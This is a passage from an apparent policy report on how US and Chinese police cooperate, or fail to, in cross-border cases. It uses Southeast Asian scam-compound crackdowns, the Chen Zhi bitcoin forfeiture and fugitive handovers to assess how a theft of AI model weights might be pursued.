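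None of this deals with the copy of the weights on the seized server. To get it back, the United States has to accept whatever terms China sets for sending it, and the Agreement doesn't require China to delete its own copies. American prosecutors could ask for deletion as a special procedure, and for an FBI technician to be present, but they couldn't check afterwards whether any copies remained. A lab might reasonably prefer that a hosting company wipe the server before police seize it, even though this would destroy evidence. If the lab wants both the evidence and the deletion, it should ask for the logs and account records first, and for the weights to be erased once an expert has confirmed that they match its own.

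### Whose complaint is stronger

Chinese officials see the blocking laws as a defence of sovereignty. China passed the Judicial Assistance Law seven months after Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. In its letters to Howell, the Ministry of Justice insisted that the Agreement was the only legal way for foreign authorities to obtain criminal evidence in China. The objection has some merit. The appeals court acknowledged that Americans would be "affronted" if a foreign court tried to make someone break American law in the United States, and the rule that stops Google from sending messages to the MPS resembles a blocking law.

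American officials complain mainly that the route China insists on rarely works. Improving China's responses to requests for evidence was a stated goal of the Justice Department's China Initiative in November 2018, and the bank subpoenas may have been part of that effort, according to Paul, Weiss' *Court Finds that U.S. Investigative Interests Outweigh Violation of Chinese Law*. On the evidence, the American complaint is stronger than China's. A government can fairly require foreign police to use an official channel, but the requirement is hard to defend if most requests through it produce nothing. However, each subpoena that bypasses the channel gives Beijing another example of American overreach, and Decree 835 gives it more ways to respond.

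### Leads that the police can still exchange

The blocking laws restrict companies and individuals but leave the MPS free to share what it knows. Chinese police can tell the FBI that an account exists, that they have copied a server, or that they have arrested its owner. The laws don't cover information that the FBI sends to China, forum posts, public cryptocurrency transactions, or records that the lab collected on its own network. They also don't restrict preserving a server, because the data stays in China.

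Police cooperation has handled far more requests than legal assistance. According to FATF, China received 13,946 requests through police cooperation between 2012 and 2017, and the United States sent about 230 investigation requests a year. FATF does not say how many of the American requests succeeded. China's financial intelligence centre, which analyses suspicious payments, took an average of six to eight working days to answer urgent foreign requests in 2016, though some of its counterparts complained that the answers were formalistic and had little substance. More recently, China Daily reported that police in Tianjin arrested a drug suspect named Gong in February 2026 on information from the United States, where officers had already arrested an American in the same case.

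A lead of this kind can also produce evidence without a formal request. If the MPS gave the FBI the Gmail address a thief had used to rent the Hangzhou server, the FBI could get a warrant for the account in California. Google would supply the messages with the certification that an American court needs. The FBI should therefore ask the MPS first for identifiers that could lead to evidence outside China, such as email addresses, phone numbers, cryptocurrency wallets and the IP addresses the customer logged in from.

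## Predicting when China will act: the crackdown on scam compounds

No Chinese law stops the MPS from telling the FBI who rented a server, so the ministry can choose whether to answer. The best recent evidence of what motivates the ministry to act is its campaign against scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, where workers defraud people online. Since 2023 China has brought home tens of thousands of suspects and executed some gang leaders, but it has left other gangs alone.

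Chinese criminals built much of this industry. Many moved their gambling businesses to Southeast Asia after Xi began his anti-corruption campaign in 2012, according to *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025), a report to the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. During the pandemic China called many of its citizens home, so the casinos lost workers and customers. The gangs then turned empty hotels into fraud centres and staffed them with trafficked people. Their usual method is "pig butchering", in which a scammer befriends someone over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, estimates that the compounds make $50 billion to $75 billion a year and rely on at least 300,000 trafficked workers.

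These gangs are also plausible buyers of stolen model weights. The commission's *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026) cites former compound workers who told Reuters that ChatGPT was the AI tool they used most. It also cites a Chinese-language advertiser that claimed to have installed face-swapping software at more than 1,000 compounds. A stolen model that didn't refuse requests would be useful to them, though criminals already get around ordinary chatbots' refusals fairly easily.

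### Northern Myanmar

China's harshest campaign was in Kokang, a Chinese-speaking part of Myanmar on the border with Yunnan province. Four families ran much of the fraud there under the protection of Myanmar's military. The gangs targeted Chinese people and held others captive as workers. In the summer of 2023 *No More Bets*, a hit Chinese film about people trapped in a compound, spread alarm about the compounds. That October three rebel armies attacked Kokang and promised to wipe out the scam business, and many analysts think Beijing tacitly approved. In November Chinese police issued warrants for leaders of the Ming family, one of the four. By the end of January 2024, they said, Myanmar had handed over about 44,000 suspects, including the heads of the other three families.

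In September 2025 a court in Wenzhou sentenced 11 members of the Ming group to death. It found that the group's gambling and fraud had brought in more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) and blamed the group for the deaths of 14 Chinese citizens. In November a Shenzhen court sentenced five members of the Bai family's group to death. China executed the 11 Ming members in January 2026 and four of the Bai group a few days later.

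The Chinese government had known about the problem for years. China's first reported pig-butchering cases date from 2018, and by March 2021 the MPS was publishing video of young men it had arrested for fraud in northern Myanmar. The crackdown displaced the industry as much as it reduced it, since many compounds moved to Myanmar's border with Thailand.

### The Thai border

In January 2025 criminals abducted a Chinese actor, Wang Xing, in Thailand and took him to a scam compound in Myanmar. Chinese tourist arrivals in Thailand reportedly fell by 33%. On February 6 the Thai prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, met Xi in Beijing and promised closer police cooperation. Later that month Thailand let Chinese security forces take part in cross-border raids, and charter flights then took thousands of Chinese citizens home. Thai academics and opposition politicians objected that the Chinese role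 violated Thailand's sovereignty. The commission argues that Beijing used the scam problem to get its police into a country that had long kept them out.

She Zhijiang launched a $15 billion "smart city" in 2017 at Shwe Kokko, on Myanmar's border with Thailand. Xinhua promoted it as a model of cooperation, senior Chinese embassy officials attended the signing, and Chinese state-owned firms won construction contracts. After the town became notorious for online fraud, Beijing denied that the project had ever been part of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. China issued an international warrant for She in 2022. Thailand arrested him that year and extradited him to China in November 2025.

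Wan Kuok-koi, a Macau gangster known as Broken Tooth, agreed with a local militia in 2019 to build another zone, which became a cluster of scam compounds. He also founded an association that spreads Beijing's views on Taiwan and Hong Kong. Price (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, said that China had still not acted against his scam centres, although the United States had sanctioned him in 2020. The commission concludes that Beijing tolerates criminals who support its agenda. She's case complicates this conclusion, because he had also presented his business as patriotic but lost Beijing's protection once the business became an embarrassment.

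### Chen Zhi and the bitcoin

Chen Zhi was born in Fujian, China, started with a small internet café and moved into Cambodian property in 2011. He took Cambodian citizenship in 2014 and about a year later founded the Prince Group, a conglomerate with businesses in more than 30 countries. On October 14, 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn published an indictment charging him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced-Labor Scam Compounds*, he ran compounds where trafficked workers defrauded people around the world under threat of violence, and a network in Brooklyn helped launder money from more than 250 American victims. Chen faces up to 40 years in prison if convicted, but no court has tested the allegations.

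The same day, the prosecutors filed a civil forfeiture complaint, a lawsuit against property instead of a person, for about 127,271 bitcoin that they said came from the fraud. The government already held the coins, then worth about $15 billion. The complaint was the largest forfeiture action in the department's history.

The Bureau's *How a $15 Billion Fujian Scam Empire That Preyed on Americans* also quotes prosecutors as alleging in the complaint that Chen and his associates used political influence to protect the compounds from police in several countries, including from the MPS and the MSS. The MPS can't have welcomed that accusation. Prosecutors also allege that Prince executives bribed officials for advance notice of raids, and the commission goes further, saying the bribes went to officials of the two Chinese ministries.

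Cambodia stripped Chen of his citizenship in December and handed him to China on January 6, 2026. The MPS stressed that he was a Chinese national and that China would handle the case, according to VietTimes' *Chen Zhi bị đưa về Trung Quốc*, which is based partly on Chinese reporting. The American announcement had listed him under Britain and Cambodia. The ministry's insistence is a little surprising, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality and citizens who settle abroad and naturalise there normally lose their Chinese citizenship. His nationality matters in practice because China never extradites its own citizens.

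It isn't clear how much the American indictment contributed to Chen's arrest. Cambodia said it had investigated him with Beijing for several months beforehand, so the investigation could have started before the indictment or soon after it. Chinese police had reportedly been looking into the group's gambling business since 2020. Beijing may have wanted to punish Chen, to keep an American court from hearing about his Chinese protectors, or both. The FBI lost access to a man it had spent years investigating.

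The United States still has the money, and the two governments disagree about how the US obtained it. On December 29, 2020, hackers emptied the wallets of LuBian, Prince's bitcoin-mining operation, according to VnExpress' *Bí ẩn 127.000 Bitcoin*. They took 127,272 bitcoin in two hours, almost exactly the number in the American complaint. Chen and his company sent about 1,500 messages over the blockchain, the public ledger of transactions, offering the hackers a reward for returning the coins, but got no reply. In November 2025 a Chinese government cybersecurity agency accused the United States of carrying out the theft as a state hacking operation, arguing that ordinary thieves would not have left the coins untouched for so long.

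The inference is weak because a thief might also have been afraid to spend such famous coins. Others suspect that a well-meaning hacker took them and passed them to the Americans, or point to a flaw in LuBian's wallets. The Justice Department has not properly answered Beijing's version, because it has not explained how or when it got control of the coins. On March 10, 2026, Chen's lawyers asked the Brooklyn court to dismiss the forfeiture and to make the government explain. Prosecutors replied that Chen had no standing to take part. By then dozens of other parties were also claiming the coins, whose value had fallen to about $9 billion.

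Chen's transfer doesn't stop the lawsuit. *Byteing Back* (Cioffi, 2026), a note for the law firm Davis+Gilbert, says that the case can continue wherever he is prosecuted and that the court was accepting victims' claims after the original deadline of December 15, 2025. China might respond through its own courts, as it has in a similar case. Qian Zhimin is in a British prison for laundering cryptocurrency. In October 2026, a Tianjin court agreed to hear prosecutors' request to confiscate nearly 62,000 bitcoin linked to her alleged fraud in China, according to Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case*. A Chinese order over Chen's bitcoin would not bind an American court, but Beijing could use it in a negotiation.

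The two governments were therefore rivals in the biggest scam case. China has the suspect and the United States has the money, apparently without either having helped the other. A similar contest over stolen weights could leave the FBI worse off, because the thief would know who bought copies, and if China held him, the FBI might never find out.

### The Dubai raid

Police from both countries did work together in Dubai a few months later, in an operation led by Dubai police that closed nine fraud centres belonging to three syndicates. The FBI told Reuters of 300 arrests, $300 million seized and thousands of trafficked workers freed, as Winter reported. But China's ministry counted 276 suspects and mentioned no money, according to Xinhua's *China-U.S. law enforcement cooperation yields tangible results* (2026).

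The Chinese figure is better supported. The US announcement, *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (IRS, 2026), lists 275 arrests in Dubai and one in Thailand. *Dubai Police-led global sting nets 276 in fraud crackdown* (Ali) reports the same total from the Dubai police. The FBI's 300 is probably rounded, since in late May Patel spoke of "nearly 300" arrests (Arab Times, 2026). He also said nearly 2,000 workers were freed, but he seems to have included the Prince Group case. The FBI's account also gives the wrong date. Reuters places the raid in May, but the US announcement is dated April 29 and refers to arrests made the week before.

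The $300 million is harder to explain, because the American announcement gives no figure for seizures and says investigators had identified "millions of dollars" in losses so far. Dubai may have frozen more money later, but neither its police nor the MPS appears to have confirmed the sum.

China's contribution is also unclear. The American announcement credits Dubai with a parallel investigation, Thai police with an arrest, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, with critical information. It names the MPS as a partner but doesn't describe its work. The raid is still the best evidence that Chinese police will join a case with American victims. The centres targeted Americans, and the six people charged in San Diego are accused of defrauding them.

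China gave up little by joining the Dubai raid. Most of the suspects came from Southeast Asia, so it didn't have to surrender many of its own citizens or compete for custody of them. Trump was also about to visit Beijing. Zhou, in *US and China in 'unprecedented' cooperation against scam centres in Dubai*, called the raid a rare show of cooperation ahead of that visit.

### Does China protect only its own citizens?

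American critics say that China pursues gangs that rob Chinese people and ignores those that rob Americans. A bipartisan report by members of the US House of Representatives is slightly less critical, calling Chinese citizens the "first and biggest losers" from the scams and describing the Chinese state as both disrupting and enabling them, according to Medill's *Representatives release bipartisan investigative report on Chinese linked scam networks* (2026).

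The critics' legal evidence starts in 2021. In the MPS's video from that March, the arrested men chanted that "Chinese don't scam Chinese". A few months later China's highest court issued an opinion on fraud committed abroad against residents of China, without mentioning foreign victims. The commission argues that criminals took this as permission, and some gangs adopted the chant as a motto. China's fraud offence doesn't depend on the victim's nationality, so the opinion didn't make it legal to defraud foreigners, but it did steer police toward cases with victims in China. In July 2024 the court said explicitly that defrauding people outside China was a crime.

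Enforcement since then has been limited. The commission found at least 40 Chinese cases in recent years against gangs inside China that target foreigners, and thinks they are a small fraction of the total. Men arrested in Jiangxi province for defrauding Japanese victims boasted that they had not targeted Chinese people, and some social media users called them heroes. When the MPS published a list of 100 wanted scammers in December 2025, it described their crimes as "targeting Chinese citizens".

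The commission also points out that losses in 2024 fell by 30% in China and rose by 40% in the United States. American losses have kept growing. IANS's *US targets global scam hubs as losses soar* reports a State Department official's initial estimate that groups in Southeast Asia took $12.5 billion in 2025. These figures fit the critics' claim but don't prove that China intended the change. China had tightened its controls on banking and social media, which would push scammers towards easier targets even if its police treated all victims equally. Jason Tower, an expert on Chinese organised crime, told Congress that the domestic crackdown had driven the networks abroad, according to IANS's *Chinese scam networks target Americans*. The estimates are also rough. The commission's first report put American losses in 2024 at $5 billion or more, and its second put them at $10 billion or more.

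Chinese prosecutors also have little evidence of what foreign victims lost, because those victims almost never complain to Chinese police. A gang leader whose victims are in Ohio may therefore go free. China makes this problem worse. Its police have taken computers and phones home from raids in Laos and Myanmar, and Tower testified that China had been unwilling to share what was on them.

Besides Dubai, there is some other evidence that China helps foreign victims. The MPS pays for Interpol's annual anti-fraud campaign, which produced more than 5,800 arrests this year in many countries, according to INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust*. China also prosecuted about 78,000 people for online fraud in 2024, 54% more than the year before, and some of them had presumably defrauded foreigners. On balance, the critics are right about where Chinese police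 put most of their effort, but China does sometimes act for foreign victims when helping is easy and useful to its diplomacy.

### What went with action

Four conditions seem to make Chinese action more likely: Chinese victims, public anger in China, a host government that can't easily refuse, and suspects without ties to Chinese officials. Some of the main cases fit these conditions better than others.

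| Case | Chinese victims | Anger in China | Host government | Ties to Chinese officials | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokang families, 2023–24 | Many, including deaths | Strong | Losing control to rebels | None prominent | Mass returns, executions |
| Thai border raids, 2025 | Many | Strong after Wang Xing's abduction | Thailand, anxious about tourism | Early support for She | Joined raids, flew thousands home |
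| Chen Zhi, 2026 | Probably, through gambling and fraud | Little visible | Cambodia, a close partner | Protection alleged by US prosecutors | Took him into custody |
| Dubai, 2026 | None reported | None visible | Strong, and led the raid | None known | Took part |
| Wan Kuok-koi | Unclear | Little visible | Militia territory in Myanmar | Political, through his association | Nothing |

Chinese victims and public anger best explain the scale of China's response. China carried out mass returns only where Chinese citizens were dying or disappearing and the Chinese public knew. The Wang Xing case suggests that publicity matters separately from the number of victims, since the compounds had held many less famous people for years.

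China's leverage over a host government matters more than whether that government is weak. Thailand is not a weak state, but it needed Chinese tourists, and Zhuang and colleagues found that Cambodia and Myanmar are among the countries with the most police agreements with China. Even leverage doesn't guarantee action. In July 2025, six months before China took custody of Chen, Toh wrote in *China Selective in SEA Scam Crackdowns* that Chinese police were hard on compounds in Myanmar but soft on those in Cambodia.

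Ties to officials delay action but don't rule it out. She Zhijiang had public support from Beijing for years, and Chen Zhi allegedly had private protection, yet both ended up in Chinese custody. Beijing may want such a man back in China more once a foreign government has exposed him. China is then acting to contain a scandal, so it has less reason to share what it learns with foreign investigators.

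The cases also suggest two conditions missing from the list. China cooperated most readily in Dubai, where few of the suspects were Chinese and a summit was approaching. And it usually gained something besides the arrests, such as access for its police in Thailand, or computers and phones that it kept.

### Applying the conditions to weight theft

If a gang stole the weights of an American model, most of these conditions would not be met. The victim would be an American company, and few people in China would be angry about the theft. Some might admire the thieves, as others admired the men in Jiangxi, particularly after years of American chip restrictions. A hacker in Chengdu would probably be a Chinese citizen, so China would not hand him over, and he might have done contract work for the MSS. China would not need leverage over a foreign government to arrest a thief on its own territory,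 but that would not give it a reason to do so.

Chinese police would find it easier to get a victim's statement in a weight-theft case than in a fraud case, where thousands of defrauded pensioners never give one. A lab is a single identifiable victim with lawyers, records of the intrusion and some idea of its loss. If it gave a statement, the Ministry of Public Security could not plausibly claim that nobody had complained.

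China would be more likely to act if criminals used the stolen model against Chinese people, which is the condition that has mattered most. A scam gang might, for example, use the model to write messages to victims in Guangdong as well as Texas. The FBI should therefore look for Chinese victims early and put them at the top of its request. It should also mention any suspects who are not Chinese, because the MPS may find it politically easier to help against them.

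China has enough influence in Myanmar and Cambodia to organise a raid on a compound there, but its police might take a server holding stolen weights back to China, as they have done with other machines. If the FBI knew that a frontier model was on a server in such a compound, it would do better to ask the local police first, or to insist on a joint raid like the one in Dubai, with an agreement beforehand on who keeps the hardware.

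Speed is the weakest point of China's response in all the cases. China issued its warrant for She in 2022, five years after he launched his project, and gained custody of him three years later. Even Chen's quick transfer came almost three months after his indictment. China's record suggests that it is more likely to punish a gang eventually than to stop stolen weights from spreading in the first week.

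### If the victim were a Chinese laboratory

A thief would have to take an unreleased model or one of the few that Chinese developers keep closed. The MPS would then have a Chinese victim with a documentable loss, in an industry that Beijing has made a priority. If the buyer were foreign, prosecutors could charge the thief with supplying trade secrets abroad. The press would probably report the theft as an attack on the country, especially if the suspects were American. Judging by Kokang, China would issue warrants, press its neighbours to hand over suspects and seek heavy sentences.

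The MPS might also ask the FBI for help, because the thief could have used American cloud servers or sold the file to someone in the United States. The FBI would then have to decide whether to investigate on behalf of a rival's AI industry, perhaps against an American company. Refusing would give the MPS a reason to turn down the next American request, while a quick reply would be the FBI's best argument for getting one in return.

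The MSS might still take over such a case, treat the model as a state secret and stop the MPS from sharing anything with the Americans. If both countries charged the same man, whichever took custody of him first might keep him, as happened with Chen.

Joint work would be most promising against a gang that had stolen from laboratories in both countries. Chinese police would have their own reasons to find the server, and an American lead would help them do it, as one did in the synthetic cannabinoid case.

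## Reaching the suspect: no extradition treaty, and the fugitives China wants in return

Even if Chinese police identified a weight thief and shared what they knew, the FBI would still need custody of him before an American court could try him. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, so neither has to surrender anyone to the other. They sometimes hand suspects over anyway, usually under immigration law and when both governments see an advantage. China also wants fugitives returned, many of whom live in the United States.

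### Why there is no treaty

China has signed about 60 extradition treaties and has long wanted one with the United States. American governments have held back mainly because of how China treats defendants. The Communist Party controls the courts, which convict almost everyone who comes to trial. Police have tortured suspects into confessing, and judges can still impose the death penalty for large-scale corruption. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty, and ratification has been hard even for countries on better terms with Beijing. Australia signed a treaty with China in 2007, but its government abandoned ratification in 2017 when it saw it would lose the vote.

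France, Spain and Italy have extradition treaties with China, but European judges have made them hard to use. In *Liu v. Poland* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland could not extradite a Taiwanese man to China on telecom fraud charges because he would risk ill-treatment in a Chinese prison.

A treaty would also give China more than it gave the United States. Article 8 of China's Extradition Law requires officials to refuse requests for Chinese citizens. Many countries have a similar rule, but the United States extradites its own citizens. China could therefore request anyone in the United States but would hand over only foreigners. A hacker in Chengdu who is a Chinese citizen could not be extradited even with a treaty.

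Chinese law allows the extradition of foreigners to a country that has no treaty with China, if that country promises to do the same in return. American officials can't make that promise. The Supreme Court held in *Valentine v. United States ex rel. Neidecker* (1936) that the president needs a treaty or a statute to surrender someone to another country. Congress has since passed a narrow exception for foreigners who commit violent crimes against Americans abroad and are not permanent residents of the United States.

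Unlike mainland China, Hong Kong had an extradition agreement with the United States, but Washington suspended it in 2020 after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. The Standard's *FBI Director says Navy reservist wanted for killing his wife arrested* reports that investigators traced David Varela, a murder suspect, to Hong Kong in 2026. FBI Director Patel announced that Varela had been arrested overseas and returned to the United States, but did not say where or with whose help. Hong Kong's Security Bureau would not comment. The case is therefore weak evidence that the city still hands people over.

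### Deportation in place of extradition

The United States can deport a foreigner for breaking immigration rules, even if officials chose his case because of a crime he is accused of elsewhere. Many people wanted by China entered the United States with false papers or lied on a visa form. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can arrest them for that, but they can contest deportation before an immigration judge and then appeal, which often takes years. The government can't deport American citizens, so it would first have to persuade a court to revoke a naturalised fugitive's citizenship.

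Chinese police have more freedom to hand over a foreign suspect. Under the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012, the MPS can deport a foreigner who has seriously broken Chinese law, and its decision is final. If the ministry wanted to give the FBI an American suspect, it could deport him under this law without asking a court.

### Fox Hunt and Sky Net

The MPS launched Operation Fox Hunt in 2014 to bring back people accused of economic crimes. Deutsche Welle's Chinese-language article *China's NPC Reviews the Anti-Cross-Border Corruption Law* (2026) quotes Xi's demand that foreign countries must not become havens where the corrupt escape punishment. In 2015 Fox Hunt became part of Sky Net, an operation run by a Communist Party anti-corruption office. That April, China published a list of its 100 most wanted corruption suspects, with an Interpol notice for each, and believed about 40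 of them were in the United States.

By China's count, Sky Net brought back more than 10,000 people from over 120 countries in its first ten years, about 3,000 of them party members or state employees. Officials make up a smaller share of recent returns. *Campaign to bring back graft fugitives bears fruit* (Yang, 2026) reports that China brought back 782 people between January and November 2025, of whom 61 were former party members or officials and two were on the list of 100. China also recovered 23.66 billion yuan ($3.39 billion), about eight times the 2.91 billion yuan that Yang reported for the 2023 operation.

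The United States had sent back at least one major suspect before these campaigns. Yu Zhendong had managed a Bank of China branch in Guangdong from which he and two colleagues stole at least $485 million. He pleaded guilty in the United States, which returned him in 2004 after China promised not to execute him, torture him or imprison him for more than 12 years. A Chinese court sentenced him to 12 years.

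The returns of 2015 and 2016 followed the diplomatic calendar more closely. In September 2015, just before Xi's state visit, ICE deported Yang Jinjun, a businessman on the list of 100, and Kuang Wanfang, the former wife of another manager in the Bank of China case. Yang's sister, Yang Xiuzhu, a former deputy mayor of Wenzhou, was first on the list. She had fled China in 2003 and had been in American immigration detention since 2014. She dropped her asylum claim and returned to China in November 2016, and a Chinese court sentenced her to eight years in prison the next year.

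These returns were few compared with the 40 suspects China said were in the United States. American officials said that China often failed to send evidence that would stand up in an American court. Chinese officials saw the United States as a rich country that let thieves buy houses with public money. China's complaint has some merit, since the Bank of China managers used the United States as a refuge, but the United States has not simply sheltered such people. American prosecutors won prison sentences of more than 20 years against two of the managers, and later helped trace the money of the official FATF calls "Q".

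### Pressure on American soil

China has also tried to bring people back without involving foreign governments. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group based in Spain, describes a practice called "persuading to return". According to Deutsche Welle, Chinese police press a target's relatives at home while agents abroad follow, harass or threaten the target, and in some cases officials have tried to lure or kidnap people. Xie Weidong, a former judge of China's highest court, had moved to Canada and publicly criticised the Chinese legal system. China accused him of taking bribes, detained several of his relatives and tried to persuade him to come back.

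The Obama administration complained to Beijing in 2015 about covert agents who were pressing fugitives in the United States to return to China. The Justice Department brought the first criminal case in October 2020, charging eight people, including a Wuhan police officer, over a campaign against Xu Jin, a former Wuhan official who lived in New Jersey. Prosecutors said the group had flown Xu's elderly father from China in 2017 to tell him that his family would suffer if he didn't return. Others later left a note at Xu's house promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison.

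In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three of the defendants, who received sentences of 16 to 24 months. One was Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant working as a private investigator. He said he had believed his client was a company trying to recover stolen money. Trump pardoned him in November 2025, the same month Patel made his first trip to Beijing. In a separate case, a hotel owner in Queens pleaded guilty to helping a similar scheme and received 20 months.

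The prison sentences are short, but the prosecutions define what the FBI can't accept from its Chinese partner. American police now pursue fugitives in a working group with the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which started Fox Hunt. *FBI director meets China's public security chief in Beijing on crime crackdown* (Li, 2026) quotes Patel calling the group "already successful". An FBI agent who gives the MPS a fugitive's address for a lawful deportation may also be giving it to people who would rather send someone to threaten the fugitive.

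### The handovers of 2026

Between April and late July 2026, the two governments announced three handovers. The first was of a man surnamed Han, whom China suspected of smuggling and selling drugs. According to Xinhua's *Chinese drug fugitive repatriated from U.S* (2026), ICE sent him back "through immigration enforcement cooperation channels" after Chinese drug police provided leads. The MPS called it the first such return of a drug suspect in recent years. Han was deported, not extradited, despite the headline of Reuters' *US returns Chinese drug fugitive in rare extradition*, which noted that the announcement came ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing.

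The second was a man surnamed Liu, accused of a leading part in the kidnapping and murder of two people in the Philippines in June 2024. Xinhua's *Key suspect in overseas kidnapping, murder of Chinese national repatriated from U.S* (2026) reports that American officers arrested him in October 2024 on Chinese evidence and returned him 21 months later, on July 20, 2026. Xinhua doesn't identify the legal power used. Deportation is the most likely, but Philippine reports at the time described the second victim as a Chinese American. If that is correct, the exception for violence against Americans abroad might also have applied.

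Three days later, Chinese police at Shanghai's Pudong airport handed over an American wanted for shooting his wife and sexually assaulting a child. Xinhua's *China repatriates U.S. fugitive wanted for serious violent crimes* (2026) does not name him. CBS News' *Ex-South Carolina police officer wanted for wife's murder extradited from China* (2026) identifies him as Dan Hiers Jr., who had been on the run for 21 years. Interpol had issued a notice for him in August 2005. The Chinese announcement doesn't give the date of his arrest.

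The July handovers took place within four days of each other, the second on the day before Patel met Wang Xiaohong in Beijing, though neither government described them as a swap. Xinhua reported that the ministry listed them together in its tally for the year, with two people sent to China and one to the United States. All three men were accused of drug crimes or violence, which both countries punish heavily and neither has a political reason to excuse. As far as the announcements show, each government sent back a citizen of the other country, so China did not have to bend its rule against surrendering its own citizens, as it would to hand over a Chinese hacker.

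### The law of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, China adopted its first law against cross-border corruption, and it took effect the same day. Li Xi, the party's anti-corruption chief, had called the day before for legislation to strengthen the pursuit of fugitives, according to CNA's *China passes cross-border corruption law, expanding anti-graft drive*. Huo Zhengxin, a professor who helped draft the law, said it would turn the practices of Fox Hunt and Sky Net into a more systematic legal framework, according to Global Times' *China proceeds legislation against cross-border corruption*.

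China's law on cross-border corruption adds almost nothing for weight theft. It covers bribery, embezzlement and similar offences, along with fleeing abroad to escape a corruption case. AnJie Broad's *When the "Long Arm" Meets "Countermeasures"* (2026), a Chinese law firm's commentary, notes that the law creates no new crimes. A hacker who sold model weights would fall outside it unless the case also involved, say, a bribe to an official. Its tools for recovering fugitives are also familiar. Article 24 of the August draft, *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Anti-Cross-Border Corruption (Draft)* (English translation), lists extradition, repatriation, the transfer of sentenced prisoners and prosecution abroad, all of which need the other country's agreement.

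*China passes first law against cross-border corruption* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, quotes Peng Xinlin, a law professor in Beijing, who accepts that domestic legislation can't remove every obstacle in foreign courts. Official figures in the report suggest growing demand for American help. In 2025 China opened 505 cross-border corruption cases, up from 360 the year before, and its operations brought back 963 people. The National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption body, leads the work under the new law, so it may press the MPS to raise more names with the FBI.

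The draft also "opposes providing, under any pretext, safe havens" for corrupt people or their money. Chinese officials can see an asylum claim as such a pretext. The draft lets investigators stop corruption suspects from leaving China, but Beijing has already used exit bans more broadly. From 2018 to 2021 it barred two young Americans, Victor and Cynthia Liu, from leaving, apparently to make their father return. Their father was a former bank executive on the list of 100, and neither of them was accused of a crime.

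### What China would ask for a weight thief

China has never publicly said what it would want in return for a hacker, but its past requests suggest it might ask for someone on its corruption list, a Chinese citizen in an American prison, or a policy concession like the 2023 lifting of sanctions on its forensic institute. It would probably ask for more if the stolen model were famous, because American officials would find it hard to hide how badly they wanted the suspect.

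American law makes some of these trades easy, because the president can commute a sentence without asking a court and a convicted spy who wants to go home won't object. In November 2024 China released three Americans, and the United States freed several Chinese prisoners, including Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer serving 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets. Releasing Xu was still a serious concession. To punish a weight thief through a similar trade, the United States might have to free someone else convicted of trying to steal technology.

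The legal limits protect people who don't want to return to China. A person qualifies for asylum if he has a well-founded fear of persecution for his political opinion, religion, race, nationality or membership of a particular social group, and the government can't then deport him to the country he fled. But the law denies asylum if there are serious reasons to believe that he committed a serious non-political crime before arriving. This gives Beijing a motive to accuse a critic of embezzlement, because the critic may lose his asylum claim if an American immigration judge believes the charge.

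The ban on sending people to face torture has no such exception. Even a murderer can stay if he shows that officials in China would more likely than not torture him or allow others to. The US government can still send him back if China gives diplomatic assurances, or promises not to mistreat him, that American officials judge reliable. China gave promises like these for Yu Zhendong and appears to have kept the one about his sentence. A foreign embassy can easily check a sentence, but it is much less likely to learn what happens during an interrogation.

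There is no separate rule against deporting someone whose Chinese charge is political. His protection depends on claiming asylum, finding a lawyer and convincing a judge. It also only prevents deportation to China, so the government can sometimes deport him to a third country, which might then send him to China. In 2025 American officials planned to send Heng Guan, who had secretly filmed detention sites in Xinjiang, to Uganda. They dropped the plan after a public outcry, and an immigration judge later granted him asylum.

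A trade could harm dissidents without any American official breaking the law. ICE chooses which of the many people without legal status to arrest first, and could move Beijing's targets up the list. The FBI could give Chinese police an address or a travel plan. Regulations generally forbid officials to tell a foreign government that someone has applied for asylum, but asking China about a person's criminal record there can reveal nearly as much. In 2023 the Justice Department charged 34 MPS officers with harassing dissidents online.

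Some cases are both political and criminal. In 2017 Beijing wanted the United States to return Guo Wengui, a billionaire who had accused Chinese leaders of corruption and applied for asylum in New York. The Justice Department later sued the casino owner Steve Wynn, alleging that he had lobbied Trump for Guo's return on behalf of a Chinese vice minister of public security. Wynn denied acting for China, and a judge dismissed the suit without ruling on the allegation. Trump did not send Guo back. In 2024 an American jury convicted Guo of defrauding his online followers, but Beijing's request was still political.

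Chinese officials might reply that the United States wants China to trust American courts while it refuses to trust Chinese ones. That is true, and the difference in how the two systems treat defendants justifies the refusal. It still weakens the FBI's negotiating position, because the fugitives China wants most may be people whom American judges won't let the FBI hand over. The FBI would do better to ask for a suspect in a weight theft on the merits of the case, and to offer help with Chinese fugitives whose crimes are violent and whose guilt doesn't depend on Chinese testimony alone. Han's and Liu's returns suggest that such help earns some goodwill.

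### Which suspects the FBI could get

An American hiding in mainland China is the most realistic target. The State Department can revoke the passport of someone facing a federal felony warrant, which leaves him without valid papers and gives Chinese police a simple ground to deport him. Hiers is the precedent, but he had nothing the Chinese state wanted. China might let an engineer stay if he arrived with the weights of a model like Mythos. Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked secret files in 2013, left Hong Kong for Moscow even though Washington had asked the city to arrest him. Hong Kong said the American paperwork was incomplete.

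The suspect could also be a third-country national, though this is less likely. China could deport a Russian or Malaysian suspect, but it would normally send him home, and his government might object to any other destination. The FBI could then seek his extradition if the United States has a treaty with his country, as it does with Malaysia but not with Russia. China might still prefer to try him itself, particularly if he had also attacked Chinese companies.

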